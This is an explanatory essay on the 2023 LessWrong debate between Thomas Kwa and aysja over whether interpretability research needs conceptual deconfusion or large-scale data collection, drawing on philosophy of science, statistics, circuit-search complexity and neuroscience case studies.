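# Deconfusion or Data at Scale: Two Routes to Understanding Neural Networks

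## What are the two routes, and how did the dispute begin?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces the outputs it does. Researchers have a complete record of every number in the network, but they still cannot explain most of its behaviour. Some think the field lacks the right concepts and want more of the early conceptual work they call deconfusion. Others think it lacks measurements and would gather far more before anybody tries to theorise. Two people debated this in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Thomas Kwa had just spent a year on deconfusion and had come to doubt its value. His opponent, who writes as aysja, had studied neuroscience and thought that collecting data without a theory had served that field badly.

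### What the weights leave out

A neural network is a computer program that turns lists of numbers, which can represent text or pictures, into other lists of numbers through many simple steps. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to later neurons. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples, comparing its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations still change with each input.

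Here is a network small enough to read. It has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons:

- first neuron = max(0, x − y)
- second neuron = max(0, y − x)
- output = first neuron + second neuron

Its weights are 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. If x is 5 and y is 2, the activations are 3 and 0 and the output is 3. Most people see after a minute or so that the network calculates how far apart its two inputs are. They may also see that the first neuron is active exactly when x is larger than y. Researchers would say that the network represents the property "x is larger than y". They call such a property of the input a feature, though they dispute the exact definition. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation, as these two neurons do together.

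The description "how far apart the inputs are" appears nowhere in the six weights, so a person had to supply it. The weights also contain detail that makes no difference, since doubling the first four and halving the last two leaves the network's behavior unchanged. A reader can get past both problems by studying six numbers, but GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has about 124 million. Anyone with a laptop can run it to see how it continues a given sentence. Explaining why it continues the sentence that way, or predicting what it would do with kinds of sentences nobody has tried, takes more than the list of weights.

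### Deconfusion and measurement at scale

The word "deconfusion" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In a strategy update (MIRI, 2018), Nate Soares, then head of the institute, described the goal as being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which would give 8 = 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Then in the nineteenth century Georg Cantor proposed that two collections have the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. If you add eight new objects to the counting numbers, you can pair the new objects with 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with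 10, and so on, so 8 plus infinity is infinity. But infinity minus infinity has no single answer. Removing all the counting numbers from the counting numbers leaves nothing, while removing only those above 8, which are just as numerous, leaves eight. So you can't subtract infinity from both sides to get 8 = 0.

At twenty, Soares was a much weaker mathematician than Cantor, but he could think about infinity without getting confused because he had learned the concepts that Cantor and others had worked out. For Soares, much of the value of deconfusion is that people can pass it on to others. Once the members of a field share the concepts, they can start to build on them quickly.

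Soares thinks some ideas in AI safety are still confused in the way ideas about infinity once were. One example is the phrase "reasoning about the real world". AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, reasons only about a board, which is one reason people do not worry that it will take over the world, however much computing power it gets. A hunter-gatherer does reason about the real world, even with confused ideas about a forest full of spirits. Soares says he cannot explain exactly what the difference is without talking nonsense, so he cannot precisely state the part of the safety problem that depends on it.

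Funders can pay for deconfusion in the hope that it leads to a theory, meaning a set of concepts and relations that explains many observations and predicts new ones. But it need not end in one. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects the arguments for MIRI's research. It explains that, on the deconfusion argument, an imprecise theory or none at all might be good enough, provided that researchers end up much less confused than they are now. They would then be better at spotting, predicting and fixing safety problems.

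It is hard to tell whether such work is succeeding. Soares concedes that, for now, people must judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

The other route is measurement at scale, which means recording and cataloguing large numbers of facts about a system with little theory to select them. Its critics call this tabulating. For a neural network, it might mean running the network on millions of sentences, storing the activations, and noting which sentences activate each neuron most strongly. A program can record every activation exactly, which no instrument can do for a living brain. Researchers can also see how much data they have collected each day, though not necessarily how much of it matters.

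### A year at MIRI

Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full-time until March and quarter-time after that. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a conversation about that year that he had with two LessWrong users as it ended, published as they talked, with later contributions from his teammates. The team started as Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three more people joined during the year. Soares mentored them loosely, for about four hours a day in one week out of six.

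They set out to characterise the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a point at which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment (roughly, its doing what people want) does not. Over the months, their aim shifted to finding basic insights about how an idealised goal-pursuing mind would think. Kwa says the team mostly took up problems, realised they were intractable or irrelevant, and abandoned them after a few days or months. They learned very little from these problems.

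Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the output. He had learned to think more concretely about cognition, which was the main skill Soares wanted to teach. But the project had produced too few concrete problems, so the team could rarely tell whether it was making progress. Kwa asked Soares which other research he would approve of, and they came up with two ideas, one of them about how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on both, on and off, for some months. When he came back for advice, Soares said he had never been very excited about either.

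Soares remembers this differently, and the exchange he describes resembles the later dispute. In a reply that Bird Concept and colleagues include, he recalls Kwa repeatedly asking how to learn these abstract skills by studying the weights of a small language model. Soares would answer that it would be nice if one could. He adds that if he had seen a way to solve alignment through experiments on a small model, he would have been running them himself.

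The year is weak evidence about deconfusion in general. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Soares kept many of his own ideas from the team because he feared they might help people build more powerful AI. By his account, he had also agreed to the mentoring only grudgingly, after Hebbar asked. Kwa blames some mixture of inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. A stronger team might have made more progress, or it might have taken longer to get stuck on the same problems.

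Jeremy Gillen, a teammate who joined in May 2023, said he had learned more in his months on the project than in any other part of his life, although it had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment. He found Kwa's frustration at the lack of concrete problems odd, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was a large part of the skill they were there to learn. He thought they had managed it quite a few times.

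In Gillen's typical case, he wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that learns more about the world without changing what its goal means. He gave the agent a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, so that it could replace part of its picture of the world with a more detailed version without changing the goal. Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to collect evidence. Fixing that meant that the agent had to model its own future planning, which raised further problems and led to more patches. Eventually Gillen ran into the questions behind some of MIRI's older published work, which he now understood much better. By his own description, none of the insights were new to other people. The method worked as training, at least for him, but Kwa wanted results as well, and on that point the example rather supports Kwa.

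Kwa answered that people who want to get better at something should practise on problems that they can solve at least half the time, and the team had been nowhere near that. The lack of concrete problems also suggested to him that the project was going worse than they had expected. (It was less fun, too.)

Hebbar objected instead that he still had an active research direction, which he had started in June and credited to Soares's mentorship. He said it was not close to a formally defined problem but felt concrete enough to work on. He added that a person can have a good enough sense of such a problem to work on it without being able to convey that sense to anyone else. This is plausible, but awkward for deconfusion as Soares describes it, because the field benefits when the concepts pass between people. Until they do, colleagues and funders have to take the researcher's word that the problem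 is concrete enough to work on.

### Kwa's two questions

On 22 September Kwa moved from discussing his own year to the general issue. He was a bit sceptical that early-stage deconfusion deserved a lot of resources. He questioned whether people can get much better at it, and whether it is a bottleneck for alignment research, meaning that a shortage of it holds up the rest.

To answer the first question he had to say what deconfusion consists of. He described two steps, which researchers go back and forth between until theory and testable hypotheses slowly appear:

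1. Find two intuitions that are in tension.
2. Poke at them with philosophy, mathematics and computer science.

The team had practised on free will. Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and feels able to swerve off it but doesn't, so it seems that Asher could have swerved. But if the universe is deterministic, so that its past state fixes everything that happens, Asher could not have swerved. Kwa's reaction was that these conflicting intuitions merely use the word "could" in two senses. In one, it means that Asher feels able to swerve, and in the other, that Asher does swerve if you run the deterministic universe forward.

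In a later comment he explained why stopping there is a mistake. Someone who picks one definition and declares a winner throws away an intuition, and so does someone who merely says that each side is right under its own definition. As far as he could tell, it is more useful to hold both intuitions long enough to lay out the assumptions behind each, though he found this hard to do. That can lead to something new, such as a better theory of rational choice. Another commenter objected that nobody can discover by reasoning alone whether the universe is deterministic, and that "Asher could have swerved, because it isn't" remains a consistent answer. If so, the exercise can't be finished without first learning a fact about the world.

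Kwa thought that the history of decision theory might fit his pattern better. In Newcomb's problem a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects you to leave a second box, which holds a thousand, on the table. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you a thousand more than taking one, so a respectable principle tells you to take both. Yet people who follow it predictably go home with a thousand. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere took that conflict seriously and came to rank doing well above obeying principles that people had thought rational, and new decision theories grew out of that. (Kwa does not endorse those theories outright.)

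One of Kwa's examples comes from rocketry. Hydrogen and oxygen release the most energy per kilogram when they burn at a mass ratio of one to eight, yet rocket engines get a faster exhaust from a mixture with far more hydrogen. A commenter roughly calculated that moving to a ratio of one to four reduces the energy released by only about 10%. At one to eight, the flame is so hot that some of the water breaks up again, which wastes energy. Extra hydrogen keeps the flame cooler and greatly reduces this waste. Other commenters gave more of the credit to the lightness of the exhaust, so the question was not fully settled, but Kwa called the answer an impressive piece of deconfusion. The commenter could look up reaction energies, flame temperatures and the equation for exhaust speed, while people who study idealised agents have very little to look up.

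Kwa felt fairly competent at the second step, which he thought was basically normal research, though harder than usual in a field with few examples of the systems it studies. He struggled with the first. He never learned how Soares found a fruitful pair of intuitions, and the intuitions his teammates shared struck him as either dumb or inscrutable. He still thought people could plausibly become much better at the whole process.

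On the second question, he thought deconfusion was not the bottleneck in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents that MIRI is known for. He thought the field was moving too slowly, and guessed that alignment could succeed without its theory getting far ahead of what people know about real machine learning. He thought deconfusion might be the bottleneck in interpretability, but suggested that even there researchers might need to gather more data and spend less effort extracting insight from the data they have.

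He pointed out that machine learning as a whole is a very empirical field and added three analogies. Neuroscientists had told him they would gain more from a scanner that records individual neurons than from a theoretical breakthrough. He thought relativity would have been easy to discover with more observations. And crystallography revealed the structure of DNA after first-principles reasoning had stalled.

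### aysja's reply

aysja rejected all three analogies in a long comment under the dialogue. The main objection is that theory usually tells scientists which facts to collect. Without even a rough guess to go on, they take shots in the dark and hope that a pattern will show up in the pile. aysja was more tentative about the positive case. That intelligence has deep principles at all is, in aysja's word, a "hunch", and hard to justify, though it felt obvious.

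Kwa tentatively accepted the point about relativity. He also agreed that the discoverers of DNA's structure had known where to look because of theoretical ideas, and that good theory guides experiment early in a field's development. He then marked the passages in the dialogue where the comment had changed his mind or added context. He still disagreed about present-day biology. He did not expect curing cancer to require a unified theory of it, and he thought many biologists already look for theories. He proposed that both deconfusion and data collection have diminishing returns, but he was unsure how far along AI was.

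Kwa and aysja were also talking about slightly different things. Kwa explained that by "more data" he meant "empirical feedback loops", which include experiments that test a guess. aysja's criticism applies most strongly to cataloguing without a guess and does not apply to experimenters who have one, although it does not settle where their guess came from.

Kwa's next moves fit his side of the argument. At the end of his year at MIRI, he wanted projects with better feedback and named interpretability among the fields that excited him most. According to METR's staff profile *Thomas Kwa*, he later did interpretability research through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, before joining METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

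Another reader of the dialogue questioned the choice between the two routes. This commenter wrote that having lots of data is useful *for* deconfusion and is probably the most promising avenue in alignment research. The commenter advised preferring research that yields a lot of information about things that could matter, but thought that most empirical alignment work fails this test. The advice still faces a milder form of aysja's problem, since somebody has to judge what could matter before the results are in.

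### The next unit of effort

Nobody in the exchange thought that either kind of work was worthless, so showing that one is useful does not settle which should take priority. Rice and Manheim distinguish two cases for MIRI's research. The modest case is that it produces some value for safety, which is easy to defend but does not compare the research with anything else. The much stronger deconfusion case is that researchers have no hope of aligning advanced AI unless they become less confused about agency. That would settle the priorities if somebody could show it.

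Kwa's question, which falls between these two, is where the next unit of effort should go, given what interpretability researchers already understand and record. If a laboratory can pay one more person for a year, that person could try to work out what "feature" ought to mean, or could record and label another hundred million activations. The better choice is the one that would add more to the work already under way, so the right answer may change as either kind of work accumulates. It may also differ between agent foundations and interpretability, as Kwa suspected.

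## Can data be gathered usefully without a theory?

Suppose a laboratory hires someone to record another hundred million activations. Before starting, that person has to decide which text to run through the network, which neurons to record and what to keep from each recording. aysja's case against tabulating is about decisions like these. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can measure everything, so measuring means choosing some facts and leaving out others.
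2. Choosing well means knowing which facts matter and which ones you can safely ignore.
3. Scientists usually get that knowledge from a theory, or at least from a rough guess.
4. People who have neither can only collect an enormous pile of facts, search it for regularities and hope that a theory emerges.

Few people dispute step 1. Step 3 is more doubtful, because people also choose what to measure based on which instruments they already have, what is easy to measure, or something odd they noticed recently.

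aysja also doubted that a bigger pile would be enough. Darwin took over a year to get from the idea that breeders change animals by selecting them to the idea that nature does something similar. On aysja's reading, he had to come up with a new concept, and another specimen would not have handed it to him.

### Hempel and Kuhn on collecting facts

Philosophers debated this question long before it arose for neural networks. In *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), Carl Hempel attacked a view he called narrow inductivism, on which scientists first record all the facts without guessing which are important, then classify them, derive general laws from them, and test those laws. Hempel objected that scientists would never finish the first stage, because there is no end of facts to record, such as the weight of every grain of sand and its distance from the moon.

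Hempel argued that knowing the problem is not enough for scientists to pick out the relevant facts. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why women in one maternity ward in Vienna died of childbed fever far more often than women in the ward next door. He could have recorded almost anything about the two wards, and he ruled out crowding, diet and the route a priest took to the dying. Then a student's scalpel punctured a colleague's finger during an autopsy, and the colleague died of what looked like the same illness. Semmelweis guessed that medical students were carrying some matter from corpses on their hands. He made them wash in chlorinated lime, and deaths fell sharply. His guess was rough because he had no germ theory, but it was enough for him to work out what to change in the ward.

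Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that before a field has shared concepts and methods, a stage he called pre-paradigmatic, all the facts that might bear on the subject look about equally relevant, so people mostly collect what is easy to get. He thought the great seventeenth-century compilations of facts about heat, colour and the like were a morass. But he also granted that this sort of collecting had been essential to the origin of many sciences, which aysja's opponents could fairly quote back.

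### The end of theory?

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, argued in an essay called "The End of Theory" that scientists could let algorithms find correlations in huge databases and stop looking for models or causes. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) quotes his claim that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". Anderson credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig denied having said it and called it silly.

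The slogan draws on a sensible idea, that people can often predict things they cannot explain. Calude and Longo reject Anderson's conclusion but give good examples of this. By about 1200, some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses from regularities noticed over many centuries. In the tenth century, Chinese doctors noticed that a mild smallpox infection could prevent a severe one. The explanations came hundreds of years later. But looking for regularities could also lead people to connect the direction of a comet's tail with the emperor's chances in battle, and it is hard to tell the two kinds of finding apart without a further test or theory.

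Even with far more data, researchers still have to choose what to keep. In *What Good is a Theory?*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2008) answered Anderson with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It would produce about 10 petabytes of data a second, and physicists planned to store about 15 petabytes a year, so a year's archive would hold about a second and a half of output. A system called the trigger selects almost instantly which collisions to keep, and physicists have to set the criteria it uses.

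Andrews (2025) gives a more general reply in *The Immortal Science of ML*, arguing against the "theory-free ideal", the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input and that machine learning makes this possible. Machine learning generalises from examples, and generalising requires a concept that lets us treat several observations as instances of the same thing. Andrews also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning rule beats any other on unseen cases if you average over every possible way the data could go. Suppose you have seen 0, 1, 0, 1. If every continuation is equally likely, a rule that predicts 0 next is right half the time, and so is a rule that predicts 1. A rule does better only when its user has assumed something true about where the data come from.

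Andrews compares two uses of machine learning in biology. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its designers put biological knowledge into it at almost every stage. They gave it related sequences from other species, because parts of a protein that vary together often touch, and they penalised predictions that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds.

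The other case is a popular way of studying which genes are active in which cells. Researchers take thousands of measurements per cell, reduce them to a two-dimensional picture and read the clumps as groups of similar cells. Supporters recommend the method because it needs little human input. The biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape whose structure they already knew. They could not recover the shape from the picture, which also showed groupings that the shape did not have.

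This is good evidence against the theory-free ideal, but it supports aysja's position less than it might seem to. Andrews counts any background knowledge or concept of the thing under study as "theory", so the person tabulating activations has a theory too, since they know what neurons and words are. aysja needs the further claim that such thin concepts are not enough. AlphaFold is a slightly awkward example for that claim. Its designers knew a lot about proteins, but nobody had first worked out a theory that predicts how a given chain will fold. They needed many sequences and structures that other people had already measured.

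### What full access leaves open

Neural networks seem to be the best place to gather data without a theory, because researchers don't have to choose which neurons to record, as people who record from brains do. Thomas Fel, an interpretability researcher interviewed in *A Beautiful Puzzle* (Lang, 2026), prefers to call these systems glass boxes rather than black boxes. He says, "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

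Researchers who gather data without a theory still have to choose the inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical smaller model has a vocabulary of about 50,000. That allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens, and running them all at a billion per second would take more than 10³⁰ years. Most of these prompts are gibberish, so researchers might use ordinary sentences from the internet instead. That is a reasonable choice, but it relies on a guess about which inputs matter. The guess may be wrong for safety, where researchers worry about how a model behaves on prompts that hardly anyone has written yet.

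Researchers then have to choose how to summarize the recordings. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP layers, so a million tokens of text would yield about 37 billion activations, too many to read. A common summary lists the sentences on which each neuron is most active. If a neuron is extremely active on twenty sentences about Paris and moderately active on thousands about trains, a list of the top twenty will include only the sentences about Paris. An average would mostly reflect the sentences about trains and obscure the ones about Paris. Researchers can keep the raw activations and summarize them differently later, which is a real advantage over neuroscience, but they still need a reason to try a different summary.

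### Fifty thousand lucky pairs

The last step of aysja's argument is about searching the collected data for regularities. A small calculation shows roughly what goes wrong and how much of it statisticians can fix.

If you record 10,000 unrelated neurons on 100 inputs, you can calculate the correlation for every pair, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two activations rise and fall together. There are 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2, or 49,995,000, pairs. Suppose you keep only those that pass a threshold of p = 0.001, meaning that unrelated neurons would produce a correlation that strong only once in a thousand tries. About a thousandth of the pairs, or 50,000, will still pass and appear connected, although none of the neurons are related.

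One repair is to make the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of pairs. If you divide 0.05 by 49,995,000, you get a threshold of about one in a billion, which keeps the chance of even a single false alarm in the whole table below 5%. The price is that you miss more of the real connections. With 100 inputs and roughly bell-shaped activations, a pair needed a correlation of about 0.32 to pass the old threshold and needs about 0.56 to pass the new one. (A gentler correction limits the share of false alarms among the pairs you keep, so more real ones survive.)

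Another fix is to test the pairs on held-out data, meaning inputs you did not use in the search. If you test the 50,000 lucky pairs on 100 fresh inputs, about 50 will pass again. Around half of those will have switched from rising together to moving in opposite directions, so you can throw them out too. A third batch would almost certainly eliminate the rest.

Recording more inputs also helps a lot. With 10,000 inputs instead of 100, the one-in-a-billion threshold corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06. Inputs are quick to run, so luck is a much smaller problem here than in a field where each observation takes a day in the laboratory. Adding neurons makes the problem worse because it adds pairs to test. Looking for more complicated patterns does too, since the same 10,000 neurons form about 167 billion groups of three.

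A correlation can be real without being worth knowing about. The neurons in a trained network are related to one another, so with enough inputs a very large number of pairs will pass any test you choose. Two of them may rise together simply because both are more active in long sentences. Held-out sentences will keep confirming that correlation because it is real. If all your text comes from newspapers, held-out newspaper articles will also confirm patterns that disappear when you give the model computer code. You could check by shortening the sentences or switching to code, but only once you suspect that length or source might be responsible.

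Calude and Longo claim more broadly that most correlations in very large databases are spurious. They start from theorems about unavoidable patterns. For example, any row of nine 0s and 1s contains three equal digits that are evenly spaced. The row 01100110 has no such trio, but if you add a 0 to the end, positions 1, 5 and 9 are all 0, and if you add a 1, positions 3, 6 and 9 are all 1. Longer patterns are also unavoidable in long enough rows, including rows produced by tossing a coin. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They then prove that nearly all long rows of digits are random, in the sense that no program can shorten them much.

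The result that patterns are unavoidable is a fair warning against Anderson's view, since it means that size alone guarantees regularities. The claim about "most" correlations is weaker than it sounds, because it counts every possible sequence of digits equally, and the databases people care about don't resemble randomly chosen sequences. English text, for instance, compresses very well. The proof therefore doesn't estimate how many of the patterns in a particular set of activations are false, and a researcher would still have to test them on fresh inputs to find out.

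### Searching for circuits

Perhaps a computer could search for circuits directly, so that people do not have to guess at them. It cannot try every set of neurons, because a network with only 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ possible sets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It would need a more efficient search, if one exists.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard many versions of this search are. In a typical version, the goal is to find a set of neurons, no larger than some limit, that can produce the whole network's output on one particular input after all the other neurons are removed. They proved this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case, and most computer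 scientists believe there isn't one. The search is still hard when it is restricted to shallow networks. It is also still hard if you settle for a circuit that is only close to the smallest, at least under the standard definitions of "close".

This gap between finding and checking supports aysja's argument. Someone with a good guess about the circuit can confirm that it works on that input by running it once. Without a guess, they may have to search for it. But even checking is hard when the guess covers all possible inputs, because a circuit that matches the network on a million inputs may fail on the next one.

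Some more modest searches are fast. One looks for a working circuit with at least one neuron that it needs. A simple method is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. That neuron matters, though most of the others left in the circuit may be unnecessary. Another search looks for neurons that are active on every input in one set and inactive on every input in another. But the researcher has to supply the two sets, such as sentences about Paris and sentences about anything else, so the search can only find neurons for a concept that someone already had.

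These are worst-case results about multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of modern language models. Real trained networks could be easier to search, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they are not. They also note that programs for other NP-complete problems often do well in practice, and that some hard circuit searches can use those programs. So the proofs are no reason to give up on automated search.

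Researchers who use fast approximate methods still have to make choices. The computation needed for the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the network that it compares, so users have to decide how many to include. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that every circuit search starts with a decision about the smallest unit to consider, and that different analyses can yield different circuits for the same behaviour. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with others that mean the same can also produce a substantially different circuit. A researcher who doesn't know which differences are important can't easily tell whether such a change is a discovery or can be ignored.

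### Dufay's gold leaf

People can also get their guesses from experiments. In *Entering New Fields* (2022, first printed in 1997), the historian of science Friedrich Steinle describes a kind of experimenting that isn't guided by a specific theory. Scientists typically do it when they lack a theory of a subject, or even a set of concepts for it. They vary one condition after another, see which ones make a difference, and try to state rules that hold across the results.

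Philosophers were slow to take an interest in this question. Steinle recounts in *Exploratives Experimentieren* that Karl Popper gave the theory of experiment only two paragraphs in his famous book on scientific method, and held that experiments should answer only questions that come from theory. Steinle's counterexample is Charles Dufay, who ran the royal botanical garden in Paris and studied electricity in the 1730s.

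Dufay rubbed an enormous range of materials to see which would become electric. His rule was that an electrified object attracts things that are not electrified, electrifies them on contact, and then repels them. A gold leaf behaved this way with a rubbed glass tube, jumping to the tube and then floating away. He next brought a piece of rubbed copal, a hard resin, close to the floating leaf. Both were electrified, so by his rule the copal should have repelled the leaf, but it attracted the leaf instead.

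Dufay tried other materials and found that they fell into two groups. Glass, rock crystal and wool repelled one another but attracted amber, copal and silk, which also repelled one another. He concluded that there are two kinds of electricity and called them vitreous and resinous, after glass and resin. *Handout #2*, a set of teaching notes on Dufay, dates his paper on this to December 1733 and traces the terms that replaced his, positive and negative, to William Watson and Benjamin Franklin. Dufay arrived at the idea of two electricities by trying to save the rule about attraction and repulsion. Teaching material from the University of Hamburg classes the rule as a law and the idea as a theory.

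Dufay had no settled theory of electricity that would have led him to try copal, and he credited chance with the discovery. Kuhn lists him among the early researchers, nearly all of whom had different views of what electricity was. But some ideas did guide his work. He had learned the concept of an electrified object from earlier experimenters, and he recorded attraction and repulsion rather than properties like the smell of the resin. The copal surprised him only because his rule had led him to expect something else. Bycroft (2013), who studied Dufay and his colleagues at the Royal Academy of Sciences, treats expectations as central to which facts different groups found wondrous or ordinary.

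Dufay's success shows that his method can produce a new concept, which step 4 of aysja's argument seems to rule out. We can't infer from it how often this kind of work succeeds, because historians write less about people who experimented for years and found nothing.

Researchers can explore neural networks in much the same way, and faster, by changing one word of a prompt or setting one neuron to zero and seeing what happens. Fel describes a similar approach that compares methods instead of networks. Hundreds of methods exist for dictionary learning, which rewrites data as combinations of a few simple patterns (sparse autoencoders are one example). He and his colleagues asked which assumptions the successful methods shared, and took those assumptions as evidence about how the network is organised. That inference is risky, since methods might also share assumptions because researchers judge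 them by the same tests. Still, Fel and his colleagues developed their concepts by comparing results.

### How much of the argument survives?

Most useful data gathering does depend on a theory, if a rough guess counts as one. It seems to count for aysja, who objected to collecting data without "even a proto-theory or a rough guess". Semmelweis and Dufay had roughly that much. Neither waited for an explanation of the underlying mechanism, and aysja gives no reason why they should have.

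The argument also doesn't show that conceptual work has to come first, because the guess can come from elsewhere. A year of deconfusion could produce it, but Dufay's came from his previous experiment, and a researcher's next guess about a language model may come from something strange in last week's activations. The person who collects the data doesn't always have to be the one with the guess, either. AlphaFold's designers found a use for sequences and structures that other people had gathered for their own reasons. A general catalogue of activations might be useful in the same way, if it takes few resources to make and keeps enough detail for people with different ideas to test them.

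The argument is still strong against a project that records whatever is easiest and leaves all the thinking until the end. A funder could ask the person with the hundred million activations what result would surprise them, and what they would measure next if they saw it. If they can answer, they have the kind of rough guess that aysja asked for.

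## What does the history of neuroscience show?

Kwa and aysja both appealed to neuroscience. The neuroscientists Kwa had talked to wanted a better scanner more than a new theory, and he added that interpretability researchers already have the equivalent of that scanner and are "just missing the software". aysja drew the opposite lesson. After a hundred years of finer and finer data, even many neuroscientists agree that the field barely understands anything. (Another commenter remembered an Oxford lecturer who called 95% of the field nonsense in the first lecture of a course.)

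An example from aysja is more useful than these opinions. aysja had tried to find out whether the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, runs roughly the same algorithm everywhere. A huge number of papers described its structure. One might report that a certain type of neuron is denser at the front of the brain than in the areas that handle vision. But nobody knew how such differences relate to what the tissue computes, so aysja couldn't tell whether they were evidence for this uniformity, against it, or neither.

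In a more informative kind of experiment, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual areas do. This is decent evidence for uniformity across the cortex, and it came from researchers with a specific question. The example therefore counts against cataloguing, though Sur and colleagues didn't need a theory of the cortex to start.

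### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether the field's usual methods would work if researchers could record everything. Nobody can check this on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer, so Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the chip in early home computers such as the Apple I. The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running old Atari games. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second on the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were three behaviours of one animal.

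They also knew what a good explanation would look like, and most computer science undergraduates learn it. The chip reads an instruction, such as "add register A to register B" (a register holds one small number). It decodes the instruction, turns on the circuit that adds, stores the result and reads the next instruction. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

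Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the same by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of a few hundred more stopped only one or two. The transistors in the last group do simple jobs such as helping to add two digits, and a game fails without one if it happens to need that job while starting up. The finding probably wouldn't hold for other games. Someone who got this result from an animal might mistakenly announce the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, has a similar case. A researcher examines a hundred computers with hammer damage and correctly concludes that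 the video card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the card works.

Correlations were no more revealing. Most pairs of transistors were only very weakly correlated, as if they worked independently. But when Jonas and Kording assumed independence across 64 transistors, they badly mispredicted how often many of them switched on at once. Researchers find the same combination in real brains and often assume it can teach them how neurons interact. The chip's parts interact in a very simple way, but the correlations didn't reveal it. Some transistors also switched on at rates that tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although the five in the published examples had no direct role in setting it.

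Another analysis, which reduced all the activity to six patterns, did better. One pattern matched the chip's clock, which keeps its parts in step, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could identify these only because they compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

This is strong evidence against the idea that understanding follows automatically from complete data. It is weaker evidence that the data were good enough, because they covered every transistor but only while the chip started up three games, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. You could run one program that only adds and another that only copies numbers, and see which transistors matter only to the first. To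 write those programs, you need only a rough guess that the chip adds, which is far less than a theory of processors.

Jonas and Kording mainly recommend developing methods of analysis on systems people already understand, since a method that fails on a simple chip is unlikely to work on a brain. Kwa could also cite this recommendation, because better methods are more or less the software he said was missing.

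### What the worm's map left out

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of nearly every neuron and connection in *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Neuroscientists now call such a map a connectome. The worm has 302 neurons and roughly ten thousand synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

The map was immediately useful to people with a specific question. Martin Chalfie, working with the mapmakers, used the wiring to choose which neurons to kill with a laser, and found which ones a worm needs to back away from a touch on its head. But the map alone is a poor guide to what the neurons will do. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recent recordings in which the worm's wiring alone was a poor predictor of how activity spreads from one neuron to others. One reason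 is that neurons also release chemicals that affect distant neurons without a synapse.

The map also doesn't give the strength of each connection or show directly whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C. If both excite C, C may be active whenever either of them is. If A excites C but B inhibits it, C may be active only when A is active and B is not. The two circuits look identical on the map. Having such a map is like knowing which weights in an artificial network are not zero without knowing their values.

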